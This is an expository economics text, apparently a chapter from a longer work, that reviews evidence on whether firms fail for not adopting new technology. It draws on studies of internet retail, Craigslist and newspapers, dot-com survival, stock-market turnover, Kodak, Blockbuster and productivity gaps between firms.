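Adopters and non-adopters are harder to compare for the internet than for factory computers, because within a few years almost every business used the internet for something. *Online vs. Offline Competition* (Lieber and Syverson, 2010) describes a study by Forman and colleagues of technology use at more than 300,000 American establishments between 1998 and 2000. In most industries, about 90% used the internet for basic purposes such as email or a website. Only 12% had used it to change their internal operations or to offer a new service. Few establishments were therefore non-adopters if basic use counts as adoption, but the large majority were if only the more advanced uses count.

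Customers moved online sooner in some places than in others. If online shopping closes stores, more stores should close where people took it up early than where they took it up late. Comparing these places removes the effect of anything that hit the whole country at once, such as a recession. The comparison can show how much local businesses lost when their customers gained an alternative, but not whether a website would have helped them, because it measures what customers did rather than what stores did.

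### How easier comparison shopping hurts high-cost sellers

Goldmanis, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2008), in *E-commerce and the Market Structure of Retail Industries*, treat the internet as making prices easier to compare. In their model, shoppers know the general range of prices but have to visit a store to learn its prices. Each visit has a search cost in time and effort, which is higher for some shoppers than for others. Shoppers keep looking as long as the expected saving from one more visit exceeds their search cost.

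Suppose half of all stores charge $20 for a book and half charge $24. A shopper who has found it for $24 has an even chance of saving $4 at the next store, so the expected saving is $2. If another visit costs the equivalent of $3, the shopper buys the book for $24. If the internet cuts that cost to 50 cents, the shopper keeps looking.

Stores in the model have different unit costs, and they all pay the same overheads. In the version that the researchers could solve exactly, each store charges a price halfway between its own unit cost and the highest price that any shopper will accept:

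p = (c + r) / 2

Here p is the store's price, c is its unit cost and r is the highest price buyers will accept. The store's sales are proportional to r − c. If r is $30, a store with a unit cost of $20 charges $25 and one with a unit cost of $26 charges $28. The low-cost store sells 2.5 times as much as the high-cost one.

Now suppose easier searching lowers r to $27. The low-cost store cuts its price to $23.50, and its margin falls from $5 to $3.50. The high-cost store cuts its price to $26.50, and its margin falls from $2 to $0.50. The low-cost store now sells seven times as much as the high-cost one. Stores with the highest costs close because they can no longer pay their overheads. Those with the lowest costs gain enough customers to earn more than before.

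Stores in this model don't choose whether to use the internet. The ones that close already had high costs, and they close because their customers can now find a better price more easily.

### Travel agencies, bookstores and car dealers

Goldmanis and colleagues tested the model with official counts of travel agencies, bookstores and new-car dealers from 1994 to 2003. They divided the continental United States into 345 local markets. A survey of about 55,000 people asked when each person had first bought something online, which gave the share of online shoppers in each market and year. The official counts don't record an outlet's costs, so the researchers used its number of employees as a rough guide to them, assuming that outlets with lower costs grow larger. The table, calculated from their figures, groups the outlets by size.

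| Outlets by number of employees | 1994 | 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agencies, under 10 | 24,960 | 16,421 | –34% |
| Travel agencies, 10 to 49 | 2,880 | 2,083 | –28% |
| Travel agencies, 50 or more | 278 | 356 | +28% |
| Bookstores, under 10 | 10,465 | 7,393 | –29% |
| Bookstores, 10 to 49 | 2,906 | 3,146 | +8% |
| Bookstores, 50 or more | 149 | 497 | +234% |
| Car dealers, under 10 | 4,439 | 6,545 | +47% |
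| Car dealers, 10 to 49 | 13,159 | 11,631 | –12% |
| Car dealers, 50 or more | 6,532 | 8,531 | +31% |

Travel agencies declined the most. Their number peaked at 29,452 in 1997 and fell by 36% over the next six years, or about 7% a year. This decline equals closures minus openings. If 12% of agencies closed in a normal year and new ones replaced them all, a drop in openings from 12% to 5% would have produced the same decline without any extra closures. Openings probably fell and closures probably rose, but the counts don't show how much each contributed.

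The number of agencies fell most from 2001 to 2002, by 14.5%, when the September 2001 attacks also cut air travel. Even if new agencies had kept opening at 12% a year, only a little over a quarter of agencies would have closed that year, about half the rate that rapid closure requires.

The number of bookstores with fewer than 20 employees fell by 27% over the nine years. Nearly half of that fall happened by 1997, before online shopping took off, while chains such as Barnes & Noble and Borders were opening much larger stores. The internet also seems to have contributed to the decline. Where the share of people buying online rose by an extra 15 percentage points, the number of bookstores fell by about 5% more than elsewhere, and the number with 10 to 19 employees fell by about 12% more. The growth of large bookstores had no clear connection to local online shopping.

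Car dealers are the closest match to the model, because state franchise laws made it extremely hard to sell new cars only online. Buyers could use the internet to compare dealers, but they still had to buy from one. The total number of dealers rose by 11%. Where online shopping grew faster, the number of dealers with 20 to 49 employees fell relative to other places, and the number with 50 to 249 rose.

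The mid-sized dealers didn't necessarily close. The official counts don't follow individual businesses, so a dealer that grew from 45 employees to 55 would move from one row of the table to the next. Between 1994 and 2003 the middle group shrank by about 1,500 dealers and the largest group grew by about 2,000. Growth among existing dealers could account for the whole change. That explanation can't work for travel agencies or bookstores, because their total numbers fell.

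### Why a website could not save most travel agencies

After removing national trends, Goldmanis and colleagues found no measurable connection between how fast online shopping grew in a local market and how many small travel agencies it lost. Without that adjustment, a 15-percentage-point rise in the share of people buying online in a market was associated with a 21% fall in the number of agencies with five to nine employees. Online shopping was rising and agencies were closing everywhere, which made the two seem closely related.

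The likely reason is that airlines cut the commissions that had supported travel agencies. Airlines had normally paid an agent 10% of the ticket price. In 1995 they capped the payment at $50 for a domestic ticket, which affected only tickets costing more than $500. They made further cuts as more travelers bought tickets online, and by 2002 the major airlines paid no commission. Airline tickets had provided about 58% of agencies' revenue in 1996. Agents began charging customers fees, but these didn't cover the loss.

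These commission cuts applied nationwide. An agency lost the same commission whether it was in San Francisco or in a town where hardly anyone shopped online, and whether or not it had an excellent website.

Travel agencies lost their income because airlines had found another way to reach travelers and no longer needed to pay agencies commissions. Using the internet to do the same job more efficiently would have lowered an agency's costs, but it wouldn't have brought back the commissions. This differs from failing through non-adoption, where a firm's rivals use a technology to make a similar product better or more cheaply, and the firm could have survived by doing the same.

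A few agencies survived by becoming a different kind of business. The number with at least 100 employees rose from 109 in 1994 to 174 in 2003, and some of these may have run the booking websites that took customers from smaller agencies. Most of the growth at large agencies probably came from customers outside their local area. But the total number of agencies fell by more than 10,000 between 1997 and 2003. A national market for online booking had room for only a few large sites, so an owner with four employees who decided in 1997 to adapt to the internet had little chance of building one of them.

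To tell the two causes apart, it helps to ask whether a firm would have survived if it had adopted as fully as its rivals. A tire maker that stuck with fabric tires in 1920 often would have, since firms that made cord tires left the industry at about half the rate of those that didn't. A small travel agency usually would have closed anyway. The same question applies to Blockbuster and Kodak, which people often cite as firms that failed to adopt.

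Small bookstores were somewhere in between. A store could put its stock online, but it would then compete on price and selection with Amazon, which could ship from large warehouses to almost anywhere in the country. Barnes & Noble was large and built an extensive online business, yet Lieber and Syverson noted in 2010 that its market share had fallen markedly.

### Newspapers after Craigslist

Local newspapers also lost income that they could not easily recover by going online. In 2000, American newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from sales of the paper. Classified ads for jobs, apartments and used goods brought in about 40% of the advertising money, or a third of newspapers' total income. Craigslist, a website that began in San Francisco in 1995, ran the same kind of ads, most of them for free.

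Craigslist opened local sites for other cities gradually, reaching 115 locations by 2005 and 331 by 2008, so researchers can compare newspapers in places it had entered with those in places it had not. Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, found that Craigslist went first to larger places with better internet connections. After they accounted for these differences, its arrival was unrelated to the size of a paper's circulation or staff, so Craigslist was probably not choosing places where newspapers were already failing.

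Seamans and Zhu (2011), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, identified the newspapers with most to lose by checking which employed a manager for classified ads. According to NYU Stern's *New Research Looks at Craigslist’s Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*, these papers' classified rates fell by 20.7% and their circulation by 4.4%. Advertisers saved about $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. This is only about a quarter of what newspapers earned from classified ads in 2000 alone, so Craigslist probably caused only part of the industry's losses. National websites such as eBay and the job site Monster also took classified ads.

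Djourelova and colleagues followed more than 1,500 newspapers from 1995 to 2010 and found that Craigslist's arrival had no significant effect on how many newspapers a county had. But papers with a classified-ad manager cut about 14% of the managers, editors and other staff listed in an industry yearbook. Although they printed as many pages as before, articles mentioning local members of Congress and candidates fell by about 30%. A count of closures in this period would miss these losses in staff and coverage, as well as any paper that used up its savings in these years and closed after 2010.

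Many of these newspapers were early users of the internet. Seamans and Zhu write that most newspaper websites in the 1990s offered their articles for free and relied on advertising. A newspaper could also have put its classified ads online, but it would have had to match Craigslist's price, which was usually zero. This might have kept some readers, but the paper would have given up the income it was trying to protect. After Craigslist arrived, the papers that relied on classified ads became less likely than others to put their content online, perhaps to protect their remaining print income.

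### Stores near new online warehouses

By the 2010s, online retailers were competing with stores partly on delivery speed. Chava, Oettl and colleagues (2023), in *Creative Destruction?*, studied what happened to physical stores when a major online retailer opened a fulfillment center (a warehouse that packs and ships orders) in their county. The retailer had three centers at the beginning of 2000 and more than 90 by the end of 2016.

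The study compared counties where a center had already opened with counties that would get one later, because counties that got a center were larger, richer and more densely populated than the rest of the country. After a center opened, sales at the average store fell by 4% and employment by 2.1%. The probability that a store would close in a given year rose by three percentage points, from an average of 13.6%. Small and young stores were the most likely to close, and openings of small stores fell by 8.1%.

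The 4% loss of sales is an average, and even a loss that small can close a store that barely covers its rent. The effect on closures is slightly larger than the moderate penalty in the earlier example (10% a year instead of 8%). If this effect lasted ten years, about 16 of every 100 stores would still be open, compared with 23 if the center had not opened. More than nine in ten of the stores that closed would have closed anyway.

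Store sales in these counties had not been falling before the warehouses opened, which suggests that the online retailer didn't choose places where stores were about to decline. Restaurant sales didn't change afterward, which counts against a general slump in the local economy. The income of retail workers fell by 2.4%, mostly because they worked fewer hours. If the warehouses had hurt stores by hiring away their workers, stores should have had to offer more pay or more hours.

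The Atlanta Fed (2021) found a more favorable result. Retail property near fulfillment centers rose in value, especially where warehouse workers were likely to live. The paper calls this evidence limited, because local subsidies to the online retailer could also have raised property values. Both results can be true, because a building's value depends on what future tenants will pay, and a restaurant may replace a shoe store that closes.

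The study of stores doesn't separate stores that sold online from those that didn't. Its result resembles the finding that American mills closed more often in counties where steam was common.

### Whether a store's own website helped it survive

Testing whether selling online protected a store would require records of which stores sold online and when each one closed. Self-selection would be a problem here too, because energetic owners with money to spend are more likely to build a website and would also be more likely to stay in business if they didn't.

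Comparing otherwise similar towns that got fast internet at different times would reduce this bias, but a new connection lets the store sell online and at the same time lets its customers buy elsewhere. Closures alone would show only the net effect of these two changes.

### How much trade stayed offline

American shoppers moved away from physical stores slowly. NBER's *The Effect of E-commerce Expansion on Local Retail* (2022) cites Census Bureau figures showing that online sales grew from 0.63% of American retail sales in 1999 to 13.3% in 2021, more than 25 years after Amazon began selling books.

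Lieber and Syverson put the online share at 3.6% in 2008. From then to 2021, the odds that a purchase was made offline (the offline share divided by the online share) fell by about 10% a year. This matches the fastest case in the earlier table on market shares, in which an old technique takes 44 years to fall from 90% of the market to 10%.

The national average combines trades that differ widely. Gasoline and restaurant meals are hard to sell online because people want them immediately. In 2008, food and beverage stores made less than a third of one percent of their sales online. Booksellers faced far more online competition than grocers and had much less time to respond.

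The 87% also doesn't measure how much business the original stores kept. Some of it went to new stores and to chains that replaced small shops, while established retailers made some of the online sales.

Sales between businesses moved to electronic ordering much sooner than sales to consumers. In 2008, 39% of manufacturers' sales went through electronic networks, although many of these were private ordering systems that predated the web. A supplier to a few large customers could have lost most of its sales by refusing electronic orders, while a hardware store could ignore online shopping for years and lose customers only gradually.

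### The survival of dot-com companies

The dot-com startups of the late 1990s embraced the internet more fully than any other companies. They have a reputation for failing in large numbers after the stock market crash, in which the NASDAQ index, which includes many technology companies, fell by 77% between March 2000 and September 2002.

Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, found that many more dot-com companies survived than most people believed. They used a venture capital fund's records to find internet businesses that had asked it for money between 1998 and 2002. They kept the 788 that had launched a website with something to sell and excluded 205 that had not. In 2004, 48% of the 788 were still offering the service they had described to the fund.

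About 14% of the dot-coms closed each year from 2000 to 2004, close to the rate in some earlier new industries. About 15% of American car makers left the industry each year from 1900 to 1909, as did about 15% of television makers from 1950 to 1952. The exit rate for penicillin makers was much lower, at about 6%. After five years, 53% of the dot-coms were still operating, nearly the same as the 51.6% for all American businesses that opened in the year to March 2019.

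Goldfarb and colleagues counted a dot-com as a survivor if another firm had bought it and still offered its service. Counting these 57 companies as exits would lower the survival rate from 48% to about 41%. However, the choice of companies probably biases the rate downward, since there is some evidence that the fund's applicants were weaker than the average internet startup.

Companies that raised venture capital or other private investment were neither more nor less likely to survive than those that didn't. Many investors at the time believed in getting big fast, on the theory that the first company to dominate an online market would keep it. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that this theory also discouraged people from starting companies in markets where someone else had a head start. If so, the survivors succeeded partly because they had few competitors.

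Companies built entirely around the internet were about as likely to close in a given year as ordinary shops. The dot-coms' exit rate was 14% a year, compared with 13.6% for the physical stores that Chava and colleagues studied a decade later. The two figures come from different periods and use different definitions of exit. The stores also included many older businesses, which usually close less often, so the dot-coms did fairly well for their age.

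## Share prices and company rankings

Because large companies rarely close outright, claims that technology kills them tend to rely on rankings. In 2016 Pierre Nanterme, then chief executive of the consulting firm Accenture, said digital technology was the main reason just over half of the Fortune 500 had disappeared since 2000. The Fortune 500 is a magazine's yearly list of the American companies with the highest sales, so a company can drop off it while its sales are still growing.

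### What it takes to leave a list

The best-known comparison starts from 1955, the first year of the Fortune 500. HumanProgress credits it to Mark Perry of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who found only 60 companies on both the 1955 and 2017 lists. Fortune (2024) put the number of original companies remaining at 49. RealClearMarkets' *Fortune 500 Firms 1959 vs. 2009* (2010) reported that 86% of the 1959 companies were gone. Shareholders are paid when another company buys theirs, so this figure doesn't measure investors' losses, though one reader took it to mean that someone who had invested in all 500 would have had only 14% of the companies left at retirement.

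Perry's own wording was more careful. Kling's *Schumpeter 1, Galbraith 0* quotes Perry as writing that the missing companies had gone bankrupt, merged, or survived with sales too low for the list, but Perry did not say how many fell into each group. FEE, a free-market foundation, gives the example of Avon Products, which ranked 501st one year with sales $4 million below the $5.575 billion cutoff.

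Fortune has also changed the rules of its list, which covered only industrial companies in 1955 and now covers all kinds. According to Mind Matters (2021), the top 100 included 22 finance and insurance companies in 2020 and none in 1955, when they weren't eligible. Over those years, manufacturing, mining and oil companies lost 65 of their 94 places in the top 100, while computing and communications companies gained only 11.

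Even counting all these departures, turnover was slow. If 49 of 500 companies remained after 69 years, an average of 3.3% left each year, while about 13% of all American business establishments close each year.

A related claim, that company lifespans are collapsing, comes from the consulting firm Innosight, which studied how long companies stay in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It put the average at 33 years in 1965 and 20 years in 1990, and forecast 14 years by 2026. Apollo's *Average tenure of companies in the S&P 500 index keeps declining* (2026) charts a fall from 61 years in 1958 to 15 in 2026. The newest source it lists is from 2021, so the last figure is probably a forecast too. *Why corporate lifespans are shrinking* (2026), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, treated time in the index as company lifespan when it said that the average S&P 500 company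 "now lasts under 20 years."

A company may be decades old when it joins the S&P 500 and may trade for decades after it leaves. The index took its present form only in 1957, so the 61-year average is presumably projected from the rate of turnover. If eight of the 500 companies leave each year, the average stay is a little over 60 years, and if about 33 leave, it is 15 years. Chase lists acquisitions among the most common reasons for a change. For example, Ciena replaced Dayforce in February 2026 after Dayforce was acquired.

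Stock exchange records separate mergers from other departures. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2004), in *Mergers as Reallocation*, added up the market value of companies that left American exchanges. In the 1990s, the companies that left through mergers were worth 26 times as much as those that left for other reasons, such as bankruptcy. Mergers therefore accounted for about 96% of the departing companies' value, compared with about 9% in the first decade of the twentieth century.

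### The stock market fall of 1973 and 1974

Share prices depend on what investors expect companies to earn, so a company's shares can fall years before it loses any customers. *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2000) uses this to explain a long slump in American shares. According to *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000), the total value of listed companies fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed near that level for a decade.

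Hobijn and Jovanovic argue that the market fell because of the microprocessor, a computer on a single chip, which Intel began advertising in late 1971. In their view, investors saw that cheap computers would transform business and that established companies would be slow to use them, because they had old equipment, managers who didn't understand computers, and employees with reasons to resist change. The companies that would profit most were still private or did not yet exist. Microsoft, for example, first sold shares to the public in 1986. On this account, the market recovered when the new companies listed their shares.

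The companies listed in 1972 lost more than half their value relative to GDP within a few years and never fully recovered. The table gives Hobijn and Jovanovic's figures by sector.

| Sector | Computers and related equipment as a share of all equipment | Fall in market value, 1972 to 1974 | Share of the sector's 1998 value held by companies listed in 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 18% | 45% | 80% |
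| Transport, communications and utilities | 39% | 46% | 60% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 42% | 50% | 59% |
| Other services | 42% | 72% | 22% |

Share prices fell furthest in the sectors that came to rely most on computers, and newcomers later took more of those sectors' value. But in manufacturing, companies from 1972 still held four-fifths of the value in 1998. The figures don't show how many companies survived, so a few very large ones could account for much of that value. Some of the older companies had also merged with younger ones, which makes it harder to separate the value of the two groups.

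Established companies always lose market share to new ones, so their losses, like closures, have to be compared with the normal rate. Hobijn and Jovanovic compared the companies listed in 1972 with two earlier generations. After 26 years, each of the three generations held about half of the market. The 1972 companies had started with a share about 11% higher, so they lost more, but the extra loss was only about half a percent a year.

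The size of the 1970s fall is also hard to explain by computers alone. Suppose companies pay out $1 a year forever, and investors value each year's dollar at 96% of the previous year's. The payments are worth $25 today. If investors learn that the payments will stop after twelve years, the value drops by 61%, to $9.70. Hobijn and Jovanovic say this is the largest fall their model can produce, and it almost exactly matches the actual fall from 113% to 45% of GDP. But a fall this large requires every existing company to become worthless, which they acknowledge didn't happen. If investors had expected the payments to halve after twelve years, the fall would have been 31%.

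### Oil prices and other explanations

The usual explanation for the slump is the oil crisis that began in October 1973. Hobijn and Jovanovic tested this explanation across 52 industries. Industries that later used more computers lost more value, while those that used more oil did not. The large oil price rise of 1979 also had no comparable effect on the market.

*Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74* (Alpanda and Peralta-Alva, 2004) defends a version of the oil explanation. In the model, expensive energy leads companies to adopt energy-saving technology, which lowers the value of the equipment they already own. This explanation also involves obsolete equipment, but not computers. It must still account for why the industries that used the most oil didn't suffer the largest losses.

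Investors may have paid too much for large companies beforehand. Oman Observer's *A warning from history about large-cap stock booms* describes how fund managers in the early 1970s bought the "Nifty Fifty," large companies whose growth seemed so certain that the managers considered no price too high. If overpricing was the cause, prices could have collapsed without any news about computers. It would also help explain why small companies' shares did nearly four times as well as the S&P 500 between 1974 and 1982, which Jovanovic attributes to large companies' resistance to computers.

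A later test gave the computer explanation less support. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2003) examined 2,218 individual companies. If investors in the early 1970s expected computers to hurt established companies, the companies that had been listed longest should have fallen most in the industries where computers later mattered most. Between 1971 and 1975, the opposite happened. The expected pattern appeared only when the paper followed share prices to 1990 or later, and even then age and computer use explained only about 1% of the differences between companies.

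Computers probably hurt many established companies in the long run, but it is doubtful that investors foresaw this in 1973. None of these tests identifies which companies adopted computers. They compare old companies with new ones and some industries with others, so an old company that computerized early counts the same as one that refused.

### New companies and takeovers in two eras

Jovanovic and Rousseau found that newly listed companies made up an unusually large share of stock market value between 1895 and 1929, and again after 1977. These periods roughly match the spread of electricity and of computers. The average age of the largest companies also stopped rising in both periods, because younger companies were replacing some of them.

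The timing is suggestive, but there are only two eras to compare. Within each era, industries that used more of the new technology had slightly more new listings, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Share prices did not fall suddenly early in electrification, as they did in 1973. Hobijn and Jovanovic note that computerized trading made it cheaper to list a company, which could have increased new listings by itself.

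Established companies' share of the stock market shrank gradually. Jovanovic calculated that the share held by companies listed before 1935 fell by 2.2% a year until the early 1970s, and by 3.4% a year after 1974. At those rates, a group's share halves in 31 and 20 years respectively. The companies that listed in the 1920s, when electricity was spreading through homes and factories, proved especially durable. They were worth nearly $1.5 trillion in 1998, despite having faced the Depression soon after listing.

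In Jovanovic and Rousseau's model of takeovers, a company with an old technology can be reorganized from outside in two ways. It can close and sell its assets, or a company that already uses the new technology can buy and convert it. They put the cost of closing at about 35% of a company's value and the cost of a merger at about 6%. The 35% figure is rough because half of it comes from an assumption about how much value equipment loses when it leaves the company it was bought for.

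One study identifies five waves of mergers since 1890 and argues that all but the 1960s wave helped spread electricity, the combustion engine or computers. But the wave around 1900 is usually called the "monopolization" wave, which suggests a different motive. A company that buys its competitor can raise prices whether or not either of them uses a new technology. Amorim Cabaco (2025) finds that waves of consolidation since 1980 have reduced American output and welfare. Takeovers may therefore have kept many companies from closing but failed to put their assets to better use.

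Hobijn and Jovanovic found that 7% of companies that joined the stock market between 1945 and 1955 had left within about ten years, compared with 34% of those that joined between 1985 and 1995. About 15% of the later group had merged, and 19% had stopped trading, usually because their value had fallen too low. Leaving the market thus became much more common among new companies during the computer era, well before most of the dot-com failures.

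### Did computers make leading companies easier to overtake?

*Scale Without Mass*, a 2008 working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee, Michael Sorell and Feng Zhu, found that in industries that used a lot of information technology, companies had changed places in the sales rankings more often since the mid-1990s. These industries also became more concentrated. The researchers attribute this to software, which makes a good idea easy to copy within a company. A pharmacy chain that finds a better way to fill prescriptions can build it into its software and install it in thousands of stores. Its competitors then have to find something better or lose sales.

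Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021) found in *Declining Industrial Disruption* that, since 2000, the four companies with the highest sales in each industry have become less likely to have lost their place in the top four after four years. Mergers, lobbying and research spending didn't explain the decline, because the gaps between leaders and their closest competitors in these areas had not changed at the same time. But the leaders' spending on their own software had grown much faster than their competitors'. Bessen and colleagues think this spending accounts for most of the decline and that the relationship is probably causal.

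Both findings can be right. The first concerns changes of rank throughout an industry, mostly in earlier years, while the second concerns only departures from the top four. A company with excellent software could pull further ahead while the companies below it kept changing places. Both studies also involve a similar mechanism, in which software lets a company spread an advantage over a very large volume of sales.

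If Bessen and colleagues are right, smaller companies can't catch up by buying standard technology. Amazon and Walmart built their own systems for managing stock and deliveries, which a regional retailer could not buy. A retailer that bought standard inventory software would be counted as an adopter in a survey, but it would still be far behind and might lose sales to the larger companies for years.

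### What Kodak and Blockbuster adopted

Kodak and Blockbuster both adopted the technology that supposedly killed them.

Kodak engineer Steven Sasson built the first digital camera in 1975. Kodak hesitated to develop a product that threatened its film sales, but it sold digital cameras to professionals from 1991 and later to the public. By 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. It filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012 and emerged the next year as a much smaller company focused on commercial printing.

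Digital cameras could not replace the profits from film, because people who bought one might buy nothing more for years, whereas film customers kept buying film and prints. Many electronics companies could make similar cameras, and phones soon took much of the market from all of them. Kodak was therefore more like a travel agency after the airlines stopped paying commissions than a tire maker that ignored the cord tire. Fujifilm, its main competitor in film, survived largely by using its knowledge of chemistry in other businesses, including medical products and materials for flat screens.

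Blockbuster, which rented films from thousands of stores, is a better example of adopting late. Netflix began renting DVDs by mail in 1998, and Blockbuster started its own online service in 2004. In late 2006 Blockbuster began letting online customers exchange their discs at its stores, which Netflix could not match. Blockbuster quickly gained subscribers, and in the second quarter of 2007 Netflix's subscriber count fell for the first time. Blockbuster went bankrupt in 2010. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) repeats the usual account that the bankruptcy followed a "reluctant pursuit" of online distribution, but this omits the period when Blockbuster pursued it vigorously.

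But the offer was expensive, and Blockbuster had heavy debts, partly because it had borrowed to pay its shareholders a special dividend of about $900 million in 2004. A new chief executive raised prices and cut back the online service in 2007. Blockbuster might have survived if it had started earlier or borrowed less, but it would still have had to close most of its stores once people began streaming films.

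### How often the standard story holds

The idea that successful companies fail because they ignore new technology owes much to Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor. In his 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*, he argued that well-run companies keep improving products for their best customers and overlook cheaper, simpler products that later take over the market. One of his main examples was the hard disk industry, where smaller disks repeatedly displaced larger ones.

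Igami studied the same industry using yearly reports on 178 disk makers. Only about half of the established companies ever moved to a new generation of disk, and those that did moved about two years later than new companies. The ones that never moved gradually disappeared as demand for their products shrank. Companies that made only the 5.25-inch disks common in 1980s desktop computers had disappeared by about 2000. This is one of the clearest cases of companies dying out because they didn't adopt a new technology, although it took about a decade.

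Established companies were slow to introduce new disks mainly because the new disks would reduce sales of their old ones. Suppose a new disk would earn $10 million in profit but cost an established company $6 million in lost profit on its older disks. The company would gain only $4 million by introducing it, while a newcomer would gain the full $10 million. Igami estimates that this effect explains at least 51% of the delay. He also estimates that established companies could introduce new disks more cheaply than newcomers could, so the delay was not due to a lack of ability. Established companies also had an opposing incentive to move early and discourage newcomers from entering.

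Waiting to switch to a new generation of disks could therefore be profitable for a time, even for a company that eventually disappeared. Switching didn't guarantee survival either. Several companies that had successfully changed generations, including IBM, sold their disk businesses to competitors, and only three companies still make hard disks.

Hard disks fit Christensen's theory unusually well. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked industry experts about 77 cases that Christensen and a coauthor had used as examples. They asked whether the established companies had been steadily improving their products, whether those products had become better than customers needed, whether the companies could have responded to the newcomers, and whether the newcomers had caused them to fail. All four parts of the theory applied in only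 seven cases, or 9%.

Technology may still have harmed companies in the other 70 cases. In some, established companies had no realistic way to respond, and in others they did respond or were never in serious trouble. The theory also sets a stricter test than "adopt or die", since a company can fail for lack of a technology even if its old products were never better than customers needed. But the result is a good reason to distrust a list of famous failures, because someone chose those cases for the lesson they seemed to support.

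### Small businesses without a share price

Listed companies employed only about 29% of American private-sector workers outside farming in 2019, and the typical business is far smaller than any of them. A machine shop with 15 employees has no share price that would fall if investors expected it to decline, and company rankings wouldn't show that it had lost a fifth of its customers.

When a large company falls behind, another company may still buy it for its brand, patents and customers, which is why mergers account for so much of the value that leaves the stock market. A small shop's main assets may be its owner's skills and some old machines, and if nobody wants to buy it, it closes. Small firms could therefore close much more often than large ones after falling equally far behind.

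Small firms may be less threatened by the kind of competition that Bessen and colleagues describe. A plumber, for example, can keep local customers without software as good as Amazon's.

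## Statistics on how fast markets remove less productive firms

Economists have used census and tax records, which cover millions of businesses too small to be publicly traded, to measure how far the weakest firms in an industry lag behind the best and how long the weakest survive. The results cover firms that lag for any reason, including old machines, poor management, a bad location or failure to adopt a technology.

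### How far apart firms in the same industry are

*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) reports that in the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. These plants are close competitors because each industry is narrowly defined. *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson 2012) gives saw blade manufacturing as an example of such an industry.

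Suppose a saw blade plant at the 10th percentile of productivity breaks even, using $1 million of labor, materials and equipment to make $1 million of blades. A plant at the 90th percentile makes $1.92 million of blades from the same inputs. Its owner could cut prices by almost half and still break even. But a customer comparing two similar blades at similar prices couldn't tell which came from the more productive plant.

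Steam lowered an American mill's cost per unit by about 9%, and electricity lowered a cotton mill's by about 8%. Many firms in ordinary industries have disadvantages several times larger than that of lacking one of these technologies.

Some of the measured productivity gap isn't real. Total factor productivity is the output that recorded inputs can't explain, so it also reflects more skilled workers, weak local competition and mistakes in the records. But most studies measure output by sales, and efficient plants tend to charge less, which hides part of their advantage. The gaps are even wider in China and India, where the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios above 5 to 1.

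Information technology explains only a small part of the American productivity gap. Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017) surveyed 32,000 manufacturing plants for *What Drives Differences in Management?* and found that management practices accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, twice as much as information technology. If information technology accounts for a tenth of the 1.92-to-1 gap between strong and weak plants, it makes a strong plant about 7% more productive than a weak one.

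A plant's productivity relative to its industry also changes. Syverson reports that plants typically keep 60% to 80% of their productivity advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next. At 70%, about a third of the gap remains after three years and less than 3% after ten. Real gaps probably last longer, because a one-year recording error looks like a gap that closed quickly.

### Splitting an industry's growth into its parts

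An industry becomes more productive when its existing firms improve, when customers move to the better firms, or when better firms open and worse ones close. Economists measure each part with a formula that Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan popularized in 2001. In a slightly simplified form, it is:

P₁ − P₀ = within + between + entry + exit

P₀ and P₁ are the industry's average productivity at the start and end of the period. For each firm, p is its productivity and s is its share of the industry's workers. The four parts are sums over different groups of firms:

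- within = sum of s₀ × (p₁ − p₀), for firms that stay open
- between = sum of (s₁ − s₀) × (p₁ − P₀), for firms that stay open
- entry = sum of s₁ × (p₁ − P₀), for firms that open
- exit = sum of s₀ × (P₀ − p₀), for firms that close

Consider an industry with three firms. Firm A stays open throughout, B closes and C opens.

| Firm | Share of workers, start | Output per worker, start | Share of workers, end | Output per worker, end |
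|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100 | 70% | 105 |
| B | 40% | 80 | – | – |
| C | – | – | 30% | 120 |

Average output per worker rises from 92 to 109.5, a gain of 17.5. Firm A's own improvement contributes 3.0 (60% of 5), and its larger share of the workers contributes 1.3. Firm C's opening contributes 8.4, and firm B's closure contributes 4.8. Entry and exit together account for 13.2, about three-quarters of the gain.

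The formula doesn't explain why B closed. A large contribution from entry and exit means that new firms were more productive than the ones that closed, not necessarily that less productive firms closed more often than others. The contribution also tends to be larger over longer periods because more firms open and close.

### Why stores turned over and factories improved

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan applied their formula to American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987. About half of the growth in total factor productivity came from plants that stayed open and improved. About a quarter came from shifts between surviving plants, and the rest from entry and exit.

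In retailing, by contrast, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* (2006) that virtually all the growth in stores' output per worker in the 1990s came from productive new stores replacing much less productive ones. Existing stores as a group contributed almost nothing, even though new technology was spreading through the industry.

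Many of the more productive stores belonged to national chains. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, estimate that large national retailers are about 35% more productive than single-store firms. They suggest that information technology and globalization helped these chains build large, efficient supply networks. A machine shop could computerize gradually, one lathe at a time, but an independent grocer could not buy such a supply network.

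Chains also spread their methods by opening stores, which appear in the figures as entries. A big-box store needs a much larger building than a small shop, usually on a different site, so a chain that replaces a small downtown store with a large one by the highway adds one exit and one entry. Shoppers can also switch quickly, since trying a new supermarket takes one trip.

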